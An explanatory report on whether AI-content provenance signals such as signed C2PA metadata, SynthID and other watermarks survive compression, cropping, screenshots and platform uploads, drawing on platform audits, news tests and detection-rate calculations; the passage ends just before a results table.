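# Do provenance signals survive editing, sharing and deliberate removal?

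## What are provenance signals, and what does it mean for one to survive?

Provenance signals are machine-readable marks or records that indicate where content came from or how it was made. News organisations and camera makers use them to vouch for photographs, and AI companies use them to identify media their models generate. Demand has grown as synthetic media have become hard to tell from real recordings. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect.

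A provenance signal is useful only if someone can still find it when they check the content. By then the content may have passed through several apps, each of which makes its own altered copy. How much of the signal remains depends first on where it is stored.

### Where a signal can live

The oldest place for a provenance signal is a file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture or sound. A camera writes the date and its model name there, but anyone with basic software can change them. Content Credentials are a more secure form of metadata. They store a file's origin and edits in a cryptographically signed record called a manifest, following an open standard from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The signature makes tampering with the record detectable. The manifest also contains a hard binding, a cryptographic hash that ties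 it to the exact data of one file. A hash is a short number computed from data, and any change to the data changes the hash. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that the binding holds only while the file's bytes stay the same.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the content itself, made by slightly changing pixels, sound frequencies or word choices, that a matching detector can find. A prominent example is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao have also adopted. Copying the content also copies the watermark, but a watermark holds little information, often just an identifying number, whereas a manifest can hold a whole editing history.

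The provider can also keep the signal on its own systems. A fingerprint is a compact description of content that a provider or platform stores so that it can match similar copies later. A provider log is a record of outputs or requests. Neither adds anything to the file, so there is nothing to strip out, and a platform can fingerprint an archive that nobody watermarked. However, every check requires a search, which may match the wrong entry.

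Signals in these places can be used together. For example, engineers call a watermark or fingerprint a soft binding when they use it to recover a manifest that has been separated from its file.

### One picture, from generator to repost

Suppose someone makes a picture with ChatGPT. OpenAI says supported images leave its tools with both Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark, though coverage varies by product, model, export path and file type. Suppose OpenAI also stores a fingerprint of the picture and a log entry for the request.

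The picture can first lose its metadata when the user saves it to a phone, and the user may not know that the metadata existed. When The Decoder, a technology news site, saved videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, the download button kept the Content Credentials but an ordinary browser save did not. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, similarly found that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms rely on. Both tests used video and computers, so the results may differ for a picture saved to a phone.

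The user then sends the picture to a friend through a messaging app, and many such apps shrink and compress images to save bandwidth. This produces a new file with different data, so the hard binding would no longer match even if the app copied the manifest across. Compression also causes the first damage to the watermark, because it discards detail that people barely notice, and a watermark is made of such detail.

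Next the friend uploads it to a social platform, which usually puts the watermark through a second round of compression and may discard the metadata. The Washington Post uploaded one Sora clip to eight platforms for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), and none of them kept its Content Credentials.

Someone else takes a screenshot. The phone creates a new file from what is on the display, so any remaining metadata is lost. The watermark may survive because a screenshot copies the image's pixels, although it resizes them and includes the app's buttons around them. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* recommends cropping a screenshot tightly around the image before checking it. Photographing the screen with a second device alters the pixels more. EBU (2026), the European Broadcasting Union's news-verification service, saw SynthID detection fail on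 a photo of a screen showing a Google-made image.

Finally, someone crops the picture to fit a new post and puts it back online. Cropping removes part of the area that carried the watermark. Reuters tested this on Meta's detector, which checks for Meta's own watermark, Content Seal. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*, report that the tool verified all 40 original images but failed on 55% of them after they were cropped to between a third and a half of their original size. With 40 images, the true failure rate for such crops could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may remove the signal.

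The fingerprint and the log stay intact on the provider's servers throughout, but the reposted copy can lose its link to them. The copy must still resemble the original closely enough for its fingerprint to match, and every crop or added caption makes the two less alike. A log entry helps only if an investigator can work out which of perhaps billions of entries belongs to this picture, using a watermark, a fingerprint or some outside clue such as a user account. If none of these is available, even a complete log is no use for tracing the copy.

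### Ordinary handling and deliberate removal

Every change to that picture was an ordinary transformation, meaning a change that nobody made to remove the signal. A removal attack is a change someone makes to erase the signal while keeping the content useful. The same crop can be either, depending on why someone made it.

The purpose of a change matters because it affects how the change is chosen. Compression and resizing do not depend on where the watermark is, and its designers can list such operations in advance and train against them. An attacker looks for a change the designers did not prepare for. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran their watermarks through 32 routine transformations and describe the result as "survival of ordinary distribution rather than security against a motivated adversary". They cite earlier work by Jiang and co-workers, in which small tailored changes evaded detection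 while altering the image less visibly than JPEG compression or blurring does. Good results on compression are therefore weak evidence that a watermark can withstand attacks. But a watermark that fails under ordinary cropping also fails against an attacker, who can crop the image too.

For metadata, there is almost no difference between deliberate and incidental removal. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that a user can easily remove signed metadata before posting, and the platforms in the Post's test removed it with no hostile intent. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) rate watermarks, but not signed metadata, as resistant to removal by platforms. They rate neither as resistant to removal attacks, and they expect the most capable adversaries, such as states, to defeat metadata, watermarks and fingerprints.

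An attacker with access to a detector has a further advantage, because they can check whether an attempt has worked. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards before anyone opens a watermark detector to the public. Google opened its SynthID portal to all signed-in users on October 6, 2026, with daily limits and a ban on automated bulk checking (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

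### Present, readable, read, shown

People who say that a signal "survived" may mean that it is present in the copy, that some detector can read it, that the platform hosting the copy does read it, or that a viewer sees a label. Each of the first three can be true when the next is not.

A watermark can be intact and still go unrecognised by a particular tool. According to Google's help page for its Gemini app, Gemini can currently recognise only content from Google's own AI tools, even though other companies have begun to use SynthID. Google's public portal covers all four adopters, so an undamaged SynthID watermark in a ChatGPT picture can be detected there but not in Gemini. Gemini also supports only versions 2.2 and later of Content Credentials, and it does not read manifests that an app has stored remotely.

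Platforms check for different provenance signals. Meta AI labels its images with a metadata property from the IPTC, the press-industry body behind a widely used photo metadata standard. In its summary of a March 2026 audit, the IPTC reports that Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-generated, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

A platform may read a signal without showing viewers the result. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator, a publication on digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without displaying it. In the autumn of 2025, Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms and found correct labels on 169, about a third. Its second audit, in March 2026, found that every platform except Instagram had correctly labelled a larger share. Such audits measure what viewers see, so they cannot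 show whether an unlabelled post had lost its signal or the platform had ignored an intact one.

A platform can also label a clip after removing its provenance signal. In the Post's test, YouTube removed the Content Credentials from a clip but added a notice in the description, which viewers had to click to open. A label on a platform's page is therefore no evidence that the signal survived in the copy that people go on to share.

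### What a missing signal means

Content can be AI-generated even if a detector finds no provenance signal. OpenAI lists several reasons its checker can miss OpenAI's own output: the content may predate the signals, it may come from an unsupported product or file type, a conversion may have stripped the metadata, or editing may have degraded the watermark. The content may also come from a generator that never marks its output or uses a mark the detector does not know. Google tells users that its portal "is not a general AI detector".

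Google's help page for Gemini says that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark in an image, Google's AI did not create or edit that image. The same page later says that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. These statements contradict each other, and the second fits the evidence better.

Finding no watermark in a picture is weak evidence that it isn't AI-generated. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated, half of those 300 carry a watermark, and 90% of the watermarks are still detectable. The detector finds 135 pictures. Of the 865 others, 165 are AI-generated, so finding no watermark lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 30% to 19%. The evidence gets weaker as generators that don't add watermarks become more common.

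A missing signal would mean more if nearly all content carried one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that to deter people from removing signed metadata, a checker would have to treat its absence as suspicious, which makes sense only if authentic content carries provenance too. Provenance is still far from that common. Young and colleagues expect most files to yield none until C2PA spreads further, and they worry that audiences will distrust genuine footage that lacks it, such as a bystander's recording of an atrocity.

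Classifiers such as Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector are meant to fill the gap. They estimate whether content is AI-made from statistical traces of style that such content tends to share, whereas a watermark detector looks for a pattern the generator deliberately added.

### Measuring survival

The survival rate is the share of marked items that a detector still detects after a given transformation, at a stated false positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that the detector wrongly reports as marked. The two rates are reported together because both depend on the score threshold chosen for counting an item as marked. Lowering the threshold detects more damaged watermarks but also produces more false positives, and a detector that reported every file as marked would have a survival rate of 100%.

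To check a picture for a 48-bit watermark, a detector extracts 48 bits and counts how many match the expected ones. In an unmarked picture, each bit should match by chance half the time, like a coin toss, so the number of matches follows a binomial distribution with an average of 24. The chance of at least t matches is the sum of C(48, k) / 2^48 for k from t to 48, where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 48. This chance is 1.7 in a million for t = 40 and about 3 in 10 million for t = 41. An operator who wants a false positive rate below one in a million must therefore require at least 41 matches, so a marked picture stays detectable as long as no more than seven bits have flipped.

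Now let a transformation flip each bit independently with some fixed probability.

| Chance that each bit flips | Average matching bits | Items still detected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45.6 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 43.2 | 90% |
| 15% | 40.8 | 57% |
| 20% | 38.4 | 23% |
| 30% | 33.6 | 1% |

Detection stays high at first, then falls steeply as the average number of matches drops below 41. This matters for pictures that are compressed more than once on the way to a repost. If one round of compression flips 10% of the bits, the signal survives in 90% of pictures. A second, independent round of the same strength raises the share of flipped bits to 18% rather than 20%, because a few bits flip back, and survival drops to about 35%. Tests that apply only one transformation at a time can miss this drop.

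The false positive rate matters just as much. If the operator lowers the threshold to 33 matching bits, the detector finds 98% of the pictures with 20% damage, up from 23% under the stricter rule. But it also wrongly flags about 6,600 of every million unmarked pictures, up from fewer than one.

For the same reason, bit accuracy, the average share of bits that a detector recovers, is a poor substitute for a survival rate. *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (2024) gives the example of a 100-bit watermark that counts as detected when more than 70 bits match. At 80% bit accuracy, its detection rate is 99%, with a false positive rate of 1.6 in 100,000. The 48-bit watermark above also has 80% bit accuracy in the 20% row, but its detection rate is 23%. The 100-bit watermark is detected more often partly because its false positive rate is looser and partly because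 longer watermarks can have a larger share of wrong bits and still be detected. By the calculation in *VideoMarkBench* (2025), a 32-bit watermark needs 27 matching bits (84%) to stay below one false positive in 10,000, while a 96-bit watermark needs only 67 (70%).

All these calculations assume that unmarked content behaves like fair coin tosses, but real content sometimes doesn't. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) tested WavMark, an audio watermark, on genuine speech and found that the decoder's output was heavily biased towards zeros, so the theoretical guarantee failed in practice. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the built-in detector of every version of TrustMark, an open image watermark, flagged between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked images as watermarked. They recommend testing for the specific bits expected rather than for the presence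 of any watermark. A false positive rate therefore needs to be measured on real unmarked files, and any survival rate that depends on it needs that measurement too.

Published figures vary in how much of this they disclose. DeepMind researchers reported in October 2025 that SynthID-O, a variant of the image watermark for outside partners, reached 99.72% detection across worst-case transformations at a false positive rate of 0.1%, against 83.37% for the next best method. Because the false positive rate is stated, readers can judge whether it suits their purpose. It would mean 1,000 false alarms in every million checks of unmarked files, and Google counts about a million verification requests a day. The public portal's documentation gives no accuracy rates. The Reuters test of Meta's detector does not include a false positive rate, so its figure of 45% survival after cropping shows that ordinary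 edits can defeat the tool but cannot be used to rank it against SynthID.

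## Does signed metadata survive sharing and upload to platforms?

Signed metadata seldom survives an upload to a social platform. It stays intact when people share exact copies of a file, but platforms make new copies of uploaded files and usually leave the metadata out. Some platforms read the metadata first and use it to label the post, so its absence from the public copy doesn't mean the platform ignored it.

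### What a manifest contains

A manifest begins with assertions, which are statements about the file. In an example from the technical specification by C2PA (2026), a camera that supports the standard writes one assertion with its own details and the location, another with a thumbnail of the photo, and a third with the hash that forms the hard binding. An AI image generator would instead state that a generative model made the picture. According to an explainer from C2PA (2025), there are 20 standard assertions. Two are compulsory: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the hard binding.

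The camera or software then writes a claim, a short record that lists each assertion with its hash, and signs it with a private key to produce the claim signature. If someone later changes an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and if they also change the claim, the signature no longer matches.

To check the signature, a validator needs the signer's public key. The key comes in a certificate, in which a certificate authority states that the key belongs to a particular company or product. C2PA publishes a list of authorities it trusts, similar to the lists web browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. Certificates expire, so the signer can also add a timestamp from a trusted outside service, which lets a validator confirm years later that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

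To create the hard binding, the signer hashes all the file's bytes except those that hold the manifest, because the manifest will contain the hash itself. A validator repeats the calculation and compares the results. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, an altered file has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of giving the same result. Unlike a watermark, a hard binding breaks if even one pixel changes.

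For long videos, the signer can hash the file in blocks so that a player can check each block before showing it. This doesn't help with trimmed clips, because validators following the specification treat a missing block as a failure and keep reporting the failure even if later blocks match.

News coverage often calls this metadata tamperproof, but "tamper-evident" is more accurate, because nothing stops anyone from deleting the whole manifest.

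### What ordinary handling does to it

Renaming a file, copying it to a USB stick or attaching the original to an email leaves its bytes unchanged, so the manifest stays valid. Provenance can also survive an edit if the editing software supports the standard. Photoshop, for example, can write a new manifest with a new hard binding and include the old manifest as an "ingredient", so the record covers both the original and the edit. A validator can still check the old signature, but it can't recheck the old hard binding because the file no longer contains the original version. It therefore relies partly on the results the editing software recorded when it opened the picture.

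Most everyday handling involves software without this support. The table shows what to expect based on how the standard works, and its last row also draws on the field tests below.

| Action | What usually happens to the manifest | What a validator finds |
|---|---|---|
| Re-saving in software without C2PA support | The software drops it, or copies it into a file whose data has changed | No manifest, or a hash mismatch |
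| Converting to another format | The converter writes a new file without it | No manifest |
| Taking a screenshot | The device makes a new file from the display | No manifest |
| Copying all of a signed text | It travels with the text unless an app removes it | A valid manifest, or none |
| Copying part of a signed text | It stays behind, or no longer matches the text | No manifest, or a failed one |
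| Uploading to a social platform | The platform re-encodes the file and drops the metadata | No manifest |

Plain text has nowhere to put metadata. In 2025, C2PA still listed text among the formats that could not hold a manifest. The January 2026 specification describes a workaround that encodes the manifest as a run of invisible Unicode characters. Copying a whole article also copies these characters, but an app that cleans up pasted text may delete them.

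Quoting one paragraph breaks the binding, even if the quotation is accurate. If part of the text arrives with its manifest, the validator must reject the manifest. Under the specification, it should also report, where possible, that the text looks like a fragment of a longer signed work.

### Missing manifests and failed manifests

If a validator finds no manifest inside a file, it can look for one at a web address given in the file's other metadata, or in a separate file stored alongside it. If it finds none there either, a signed picture that has lost its manifest looks the same as one that nobody signed.

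A failed manifest is present but does not pass every check. The specification has three grades for manifests. A well-formed manifest follows the rules of the format. A valid one also has a correct signature and a certificate that was in date and that its issuer had not revoked. A trusted one meets those conditions, and its certificate traces back to an authority the validator accepts. The validator checks the hard binding separately, against the file.

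The meaning of a validation failure depends on which check failed. An expired certificate or an unfamiliar issuer reveals little about the picture. A hash mismatch shows that the file differs from the one that was signed, but not why. According to the specification, the validator cannot determine whether someone modified the content or whether the manifest belongs to another file. IPTC's FAQ on Content Credentials (2026) adds that validation tools cannot tell malicious changes from innocent ones. A news photo that a website has resized produces the same error as one in which someone has swapped a face.

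This limits what an investigator can conclude from a manifest that fails validation. Suppose a picture carries a manifest with OpenAI's genuine signature, but the hash doesn't match the picture. The picture may be a compressed copy of something ChatGPT made, or someone may have copied the manifest from an unrelated image. The specification lets software display the contents of an invalid manifest only with a warning that the data should not be attributed to the signer.

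### The simpler IPTC field

The IPTC property that Meta AI writes into its images is a much simpler record, a field called "digital source type". Its value comes from a fixed vocabulary with entries for camera captures and AI-generated media, among others. OpenAI and Google use the same vocabulary but put the value inside a signed manifest.

The plain field has no signature or hash, so there is nothing to validate. If an editing program keeps ordinary metadata when it crops a picture, the field is still readable, whereas the crop would break a hard binding. But anyone can change the field or add it to a real photo, and nothing in it proves who wrote it. It is adequate for labelling posts by people who aren't trying to deceive, but it is weak evidence of where a disputed picture came from.

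IPTC recommends that AI companies include both signed metadata and IPTC's own metadata field, because platforms differ in which one they read. IPTC has an interest in promoting its field, but the results from the platforms support the advice. A platform that removes all metadata will still remove both.

### Why platforms remove metadata

Privacy is one reason platforms strip metadata. Photo metadata can show exactly where and when someone took a picture, and many people upload photos without knowing this. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that Content Credentials can also contain precise locations and details about creators. Removing all metadata is safer for a protester or a confidential source than keeping it all.

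The IPTC's FAQ defends stripping on similar grounds. It describes C2PA metadata as "removable by design", because many tools have legitimate reasons to remove metadata and forcing it to persist could reduce users' control. C2PA has a way to redact only the sensitive parts of a manifest, but few tools implement it well. Until more do, the IPTC advises news publishers to delete all existing C2PA metadata before publication and sign a new manifest with only the information they are willing to vouch for. A publisher that supports the standard may therefore still remove the camera's original record.

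Manifests also add to file size, because they can include thumbnails and the manifests of earlier versions, which a platform would have to send with every view. *About Metawatch* (2026), which describes IPTC's survey of news sites, accepts saving bandwidth as a reason to strip metadata from small images but asks publishers to keep it on larger ones.

Much of this metadata loss is a side effect of older systems. Websites and platforms automatically produce several sizes of each picture, often through a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers that stores copies close to users. Many of these systems drop metadata when they resize an image. C2PA acknowledged in its 2025 explainer that platforms that don't support the standard may "routinely" remove or corrupt Content Credentials.

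The IPTC says that operators can configure most CDNs to keep metadata. For example, IPTC (2026) lists images on its own website that still carry manifests after delivery through Amazon's CloudFront network.

If a platform recompressed every upload and copied the old manifest across, the files would fail validation because the picture had changed. To serve valid copies, the platform would have to sign a new manifest for each version, recording the compression and listing the upload as an ingredient. It could also use a soft binding to direct checkers to a stored copy of the original manifest.

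Signing every copy would take substantial engineering work, but probably little computation compared with re-encoding the video. Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will. The IPTC promotes these standards, however, and no platform has published an estimate of the cost.

### Reading the manifest before discarding it

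A platform can read the manifest in an uploaded file, store the result in its own database, and then publish copies without the manifest. Any label on the post comes from the database. TikTok checks uploads for manifests in this way.

LinkedIn displays a "cr" pin, the Content Credentials symbol, on images with valid credentials. Viewers can click it to see which tool made the image and who holds the signing certificate. However, according to the IPTC's FAQ, the displayed image no longer contains its C2PA metadata. Viewers therefore cannot check the credentials with an independent validator and have to trust LinkedIn's reading of them. If someone saves the image and posts it elsewhere, the next platform receives a file without the metadata.

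Conversely, platforms sometimes read the data and show nothing, as C2PA's Andy Parsons acknowledged. The IPTC suggests that platforms could use the data without showing it to viewers, to give moderators another clue about whether content came from a verified publisher. A platform may also withhold a label because, for example, the manifest records only a minor AI edit and the platform doesn't want to present the photo as AI-generated.

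### One Sora clip on eight platforms

The Washington Post ran the most direct test of whether platforms strip this metadata. In October 2025, its reporters generated a video with Sora and confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, including the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They then posted the clip to eight platforms with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the data or gave users another way to see it. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the clip, in a notice that described it as "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

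One clip is a small sample, but platforms process uploads automatically, so a second Sora video posted in the same way would probably have given the same result. The test is weaker evidence about images, which may go through different systems, and it shows only how the platforms worked that month.

The missing labels are harder to interpret because the companies had made different promises. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video, but neither labelled the clip. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat appeared to have no connection with the standard. TikTok had also said that Content Credentials would remain on content even after download, according to MediaPost's *TikTok To Label AI Content Using External Metadata*, but the Post's clip lost them.

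The version of Sora that OpenAI offered to software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. Clips made with it had no manifest when they reached platforms, so even a platform that read every manifest correctly would have missed them.

Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond to the Post, and LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record. Neither Google nor Andrew Jenks, then C2PA's executive chair, disputed the findings. A Google spokesperson said that Content Credentials were one part of the company's strategy and that adoption would take time. Jenks said that users must have access to information about how content was made, and that the industry "must continue evolving our approaches".

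### Indicator's two audits

Indicator measured labelling on a larger scale in its first audit, in October 2025, when it spent three weeks posting AI-generated images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Of the 516 posts, 169 received a correct label. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% correctly. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled videos made with its in-app tool but no other AI videos.

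For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI to the same five platforms. The IPTC's analysis of the results helps explain why they differed between platforms.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All content from Google and OpenAI, none from Meta AI |
| Pinterest | 67% | Content from OpenAI and Meta AI, but not Google's C2PA metadata |
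| YouTube | About 50% | All content from OpenAI, but not Meta AI's images |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta AI's images |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Some of Meta AI's images |

These percentages depend heavily on which generators Indicator chose. LinkedIn's 67% is the score a platform would get if it labelled everything from two of three equally represented companies and nothing from the third. The same audit would have given LinkedIn 100% with only ChatGPT images and 0% with only Meta AI images. People probably use a different mix of tools from Indicator's, so the scores are poor estimates of how much of the AI content on each platform is labelled.

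The audit is more useful for showing where the system fails. Some failures began with the generator. Meta did not appear to add Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site, so LinkedIn, which checks for C2PA data and not the IPTC field, had nothing to read. Google included manifests, and more consistently than in October, but it used a different version of the specification from OpenAI's. Pinterest could interpret OpenAI's simpler manifests but not Google's, so the label did not appear on Google's content even though Google had followed the standard.

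Other failures came from platforms that didn't check for a signal that was present. Instagram seems to check the IPTC field but not C2PA manifests, so it missed images from Google and OpenAI. Its low score suggests it also missed many Meta AI images, even though they came from its parent company and use the IPTC field. If about a third of the 105 images came from Meta AI, Instagram labelled fewer than half of those.

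The device used for the upload may explain some of this. Indicator found that it affected whether a post received a label. One possible reason is that saving a video to a laptop can remove its metadata, as Mantzarlis found earlier, so the signal is lost before the platform receives the file. An outside auditor can tell this apart from a platform failure by checking the file for metadata immediately before posting it, as the Post did.

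Both audits count labels, so LinkedIn can score well on Google and OpenAI images while serving copies stripped of their signed metadata. A platform that preserved every manifest but displayed no labels would score zero.

The companies did not contest the first audit. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record, but told Indicator on background that their labelling was still in progress and would improve. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not reply. The better results in March give some support to the claim that labelling would improve. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, asked companies facing real technical obstacles to describe them so that others could help. Such public explanations would help show whether labelling failures are mainly due to engineering problems or to the companies' priorities.

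### Changes since summer 2026

TikTok moved from general membership of C2PA to its steering committee on July 27, 2026. In its announcement, C2PA (2026) said that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. That total combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks, and labelling tools and education for creators, so it doesn't show how many labels came from reading manifests. The announcement gives no figure for all AI-generated content on TikTok, so the share that was labelled is unknown. It also doesn't specify whether downloaded videos now keep their manifests.

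A seat on the C2PA steering committee gives a company influence over the standard but has not guaranteed that the company's products use it. Meta joined the committee in September 2024, according to The Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* (2024). Eighteen months later, Indicator's second audit found meta.ai output without Content Credentials and ranked Instagram last.

More recent evidence from advertising also shows very little disclosure on Meta's platforms. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study by Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection. The study flagged about one in 11 Facebook and Instagram ad files from 509 brands as containing AI-generated media, and only two of the flagged files disclosed it. Some of the flags may be wrong, but even a high error rate would leave disclosure close to zero. The figures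 cannot show whether the missing disclosures are due to advertisers, AI tools or Meta, because an ad may never have had a provenance signal.

### How much metadata reaches readers of news sites

News publishers have more reason than social platforms to preserve provenance, since they want readers to trust their pictures. The IPTC uses Metawatch, a monthly crawl of news sites that it announced in October 2026, to check how many publishers preserve it. The crawler does not cover social media, and it examines one lead image from each of up to 20 recent articles per site.

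Manifests are very rare in these images. In the July 2026 run, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) found them in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, and four of the 15 were on the IPTC's own site. In the November 1 run, IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) found them in about 40 of 7,350 images from 477 sites, or 0.54%. The share more than doubled, but each site contributed up to 20 images, so two publishers starting to keep manifests could account for the whole increase.

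In the July results, 13 of the 15 manifests that reached the reader were valid. One had an expired certificate, and one had a hash mismatch, which the IPTC says typically happens when a CDN re-encodes an image. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, more than anyone else, and Adobe, Canva and the IPTC had signed the rest. None had a camera maker as its latest signer.

These figures are not survival rates, because nobody knows how many of the images originally had a manifest. Few cameras sign their photos, so most of the images probably never had one. The crawler checks only the published copy, so a manifest could be missing either because the publisher stripped it or because the publisher never had it.

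Older kinds of metadata give a better idea of how much gets lost. News agencies have long added captions and credits to their photos, and lead images are the ones most likely to come from an agency. Yet only 9.9% of the images in the November run had any IPTC field. The loss may also be getting worse. In 2018 the company IMATAG found no embedded metadata in 80% of editorial images, and in September 2026 Metawatch found none in 89%, although the two surveys chose their images differently.

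Over the first four Metawatch runs that the IPTC compared, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, and 18 went from some to none. The Washington Post, whose reporters found that social platforms strip metadata, had credit information in 31% of its images in 2019. In 2026, Metawatch found no embedded metadata in the images it sampled from the Post's site. USA Today went from 0% to 95% over the same period.

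## Do image, video and audio watermarks survive ordinary editing?

Most current watermarks survive compression and colour filters, but many fail after cropping, rotation or several edits at once. Google DeepMind's SynthID survives nearly all of these edits in DeepMind's own tests on images, though outsiders have published little about how it performs. Meta advertised its Content Seal watermark as surviving crops, but Meta's detector missed it in more than half of the cropped images Reuters checked.

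### Two ways to build a watermark

One common design, used by SynthID, adds the watermark after the picture has been generated. A neural network called an encoder slightly changes the picture's pixels, and a second network, the decoder, later checks for that change. Developers train the two networks together, cropping, compressing or blurring each marked picture before it reaches the decoder. Whenever the decoder misses a watermark or detects one in an unmarked picture, the training process adjusts the networks to make that mistake less likely.

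Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, write this as an optimisation problem. Let x be a picture, f the encoder, g the decoder and t an edit drawn at random from a list. Training looks for the f and g that minimise the average, over many pictures and edits, of

loss(g(t(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(t(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

The first term penalises missed watermarks and the second penalises false alarms. In the constraint, d measures how different the marked picture looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference the developers will accept.

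The other design works only with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. The provider uses a secret key to choose the starting noise, so that it contains a pattern but is still statistically normal. To check a picture, the provider runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then compares it with the noise the key would have produced. The reversal is only approximate, so the detector counts a picture as watermarked if the difference is below a threshold. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-Based Semantic Deflection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the key to nudge the first five of 50 generation steps, which ties the pattern more closely to what the picture shows.

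Liu and colleagues argue that watermarks placed in the starting noise are more robust than patterns added afterwards, because the noise shapes the whole composition, and that they need no extra training. Their system's check uses a timestamp stored in the picture's metadata, which is a practical weakness because social platforms usually strip metadata. They report that changing the timestamp does not affect verification.

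Google chose to add the watermark after generating the image, largely for practical reasons. An added watermark works with any generator, whereas a noise-based one is tied to a particular model, so a company with many models might need many detectors. Detecting a noise-based watermark also requires reversing the diffusion process, which takes a lot of computation. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run orders of magnitude more often than encoders, because platforms may eventually check most of what people share. But an added watermark always alters the picture. DeepMind compared SynthID only with other added watermarks, so its results don't show which design survives editing better.

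### Why training doesn't cover every edit

Compression mostly discards fine detail, so an encoder trained on compressed copies learns to put its pattern in coarser features. That pattern will probably survive blurring too, because blurring removes the same kind of detail. Rotation keeps the detail but moves it, so a decoder that looks for the pattern in a certain position may no longer find it. The average in the formula covers only the edits on the developers' list, so training doesn't reward a network for making watermarks that survive other edits.

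StegaStamp, an older academic watermark, was designed to let a phone camera read a hidden link from a printed photograph, so it was trained on simulated blur, noise, colour shifts, compression and small changes of angle. In DeepMind's tests it survived noise and compression every time. After spatial edits such as rotation and cropping, at their strongest, the detector found it in only about 15% of pictures.

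Developers can add more edits to the list, but only ones they think of. Gowal and colleagues found that earlier research had often overlooked very simple edits. The published tests of Gaussian Shading, a noise-based watermark, left out rotations and flips, and the tests of Stable Signature, another method, left out several kinds of image noise. Many researchers also tested each edit at only one strength, such as a rotation of exactly 90 degrees, although a neural network may cope worse with a slight tilt.

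Picking a separate detection threshold for each type of edit also makes a watermark look more robust than it would be in practice. A working detector has to apply one threshold to every file, without information about whether or how it was edited.

### Visibility, message length and robustness

A stronger watermark is easier to detect after editing but also easier to see. A longer message makes the watermark both harder to detect and easier to see, because more bits must fit into the same small changes to the picture. SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, stores 136 bits, while Meta's Watermark Anything stores 32, so Watermark Anything has about four times as many pixels per bit in a picture of the same size.

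DeepMind measured visibility by showing people marked and unmarked pictures separately and asking them to look for visual flaws. It collected 10,000 ratings for each watermark. SynthID-O added the fewest noticeable flaws and StegaStamp the most, so StegaStamp's perfect scores on compression came with a large loss of image quality. Automated quality measures predicted people's ratings poorly. TrustMark-Q, a version of Adobe's watermark, scored well on those measures but badly with human viewers.

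Logos, pixel art and images with large areas of even colour are harder to watermark because they have little texture to hide a pattern in. The watermark has to be either more visible or more fragile. Gowal and colleagues note that a provider can choose not to mark nearly uniform images at all.

Reading the message is also harder than detecting the watermark. Under the strongest combinations of edits, SynthID-O's detector found 98% of marked pictures but recovered only 89% of the message bits. Almost no picture would yield all 136 bits correctly if the errors were spread evenly across the pictures, but about 79% would if the errors were confined to pictures whose message was completely scrambled. DeepMind ran this test without error correction, which uses some of the bits as backup for the rest. Error correction would make more messages fully readable, but each message would have to be shorter.

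### Results for images

In an unusually thorough comparison, DeepMind added each watermark to 10,000 photographs, resized them to 512 × 512 pixels and applied 30 common edits. For each watermark, it set a single detection threshold that gave an average false positive rate of 0.1% across the edits at their strongest settings. The table shows the percentage of marked photographs that each detector still found at those settings, rounded to whole numbers.

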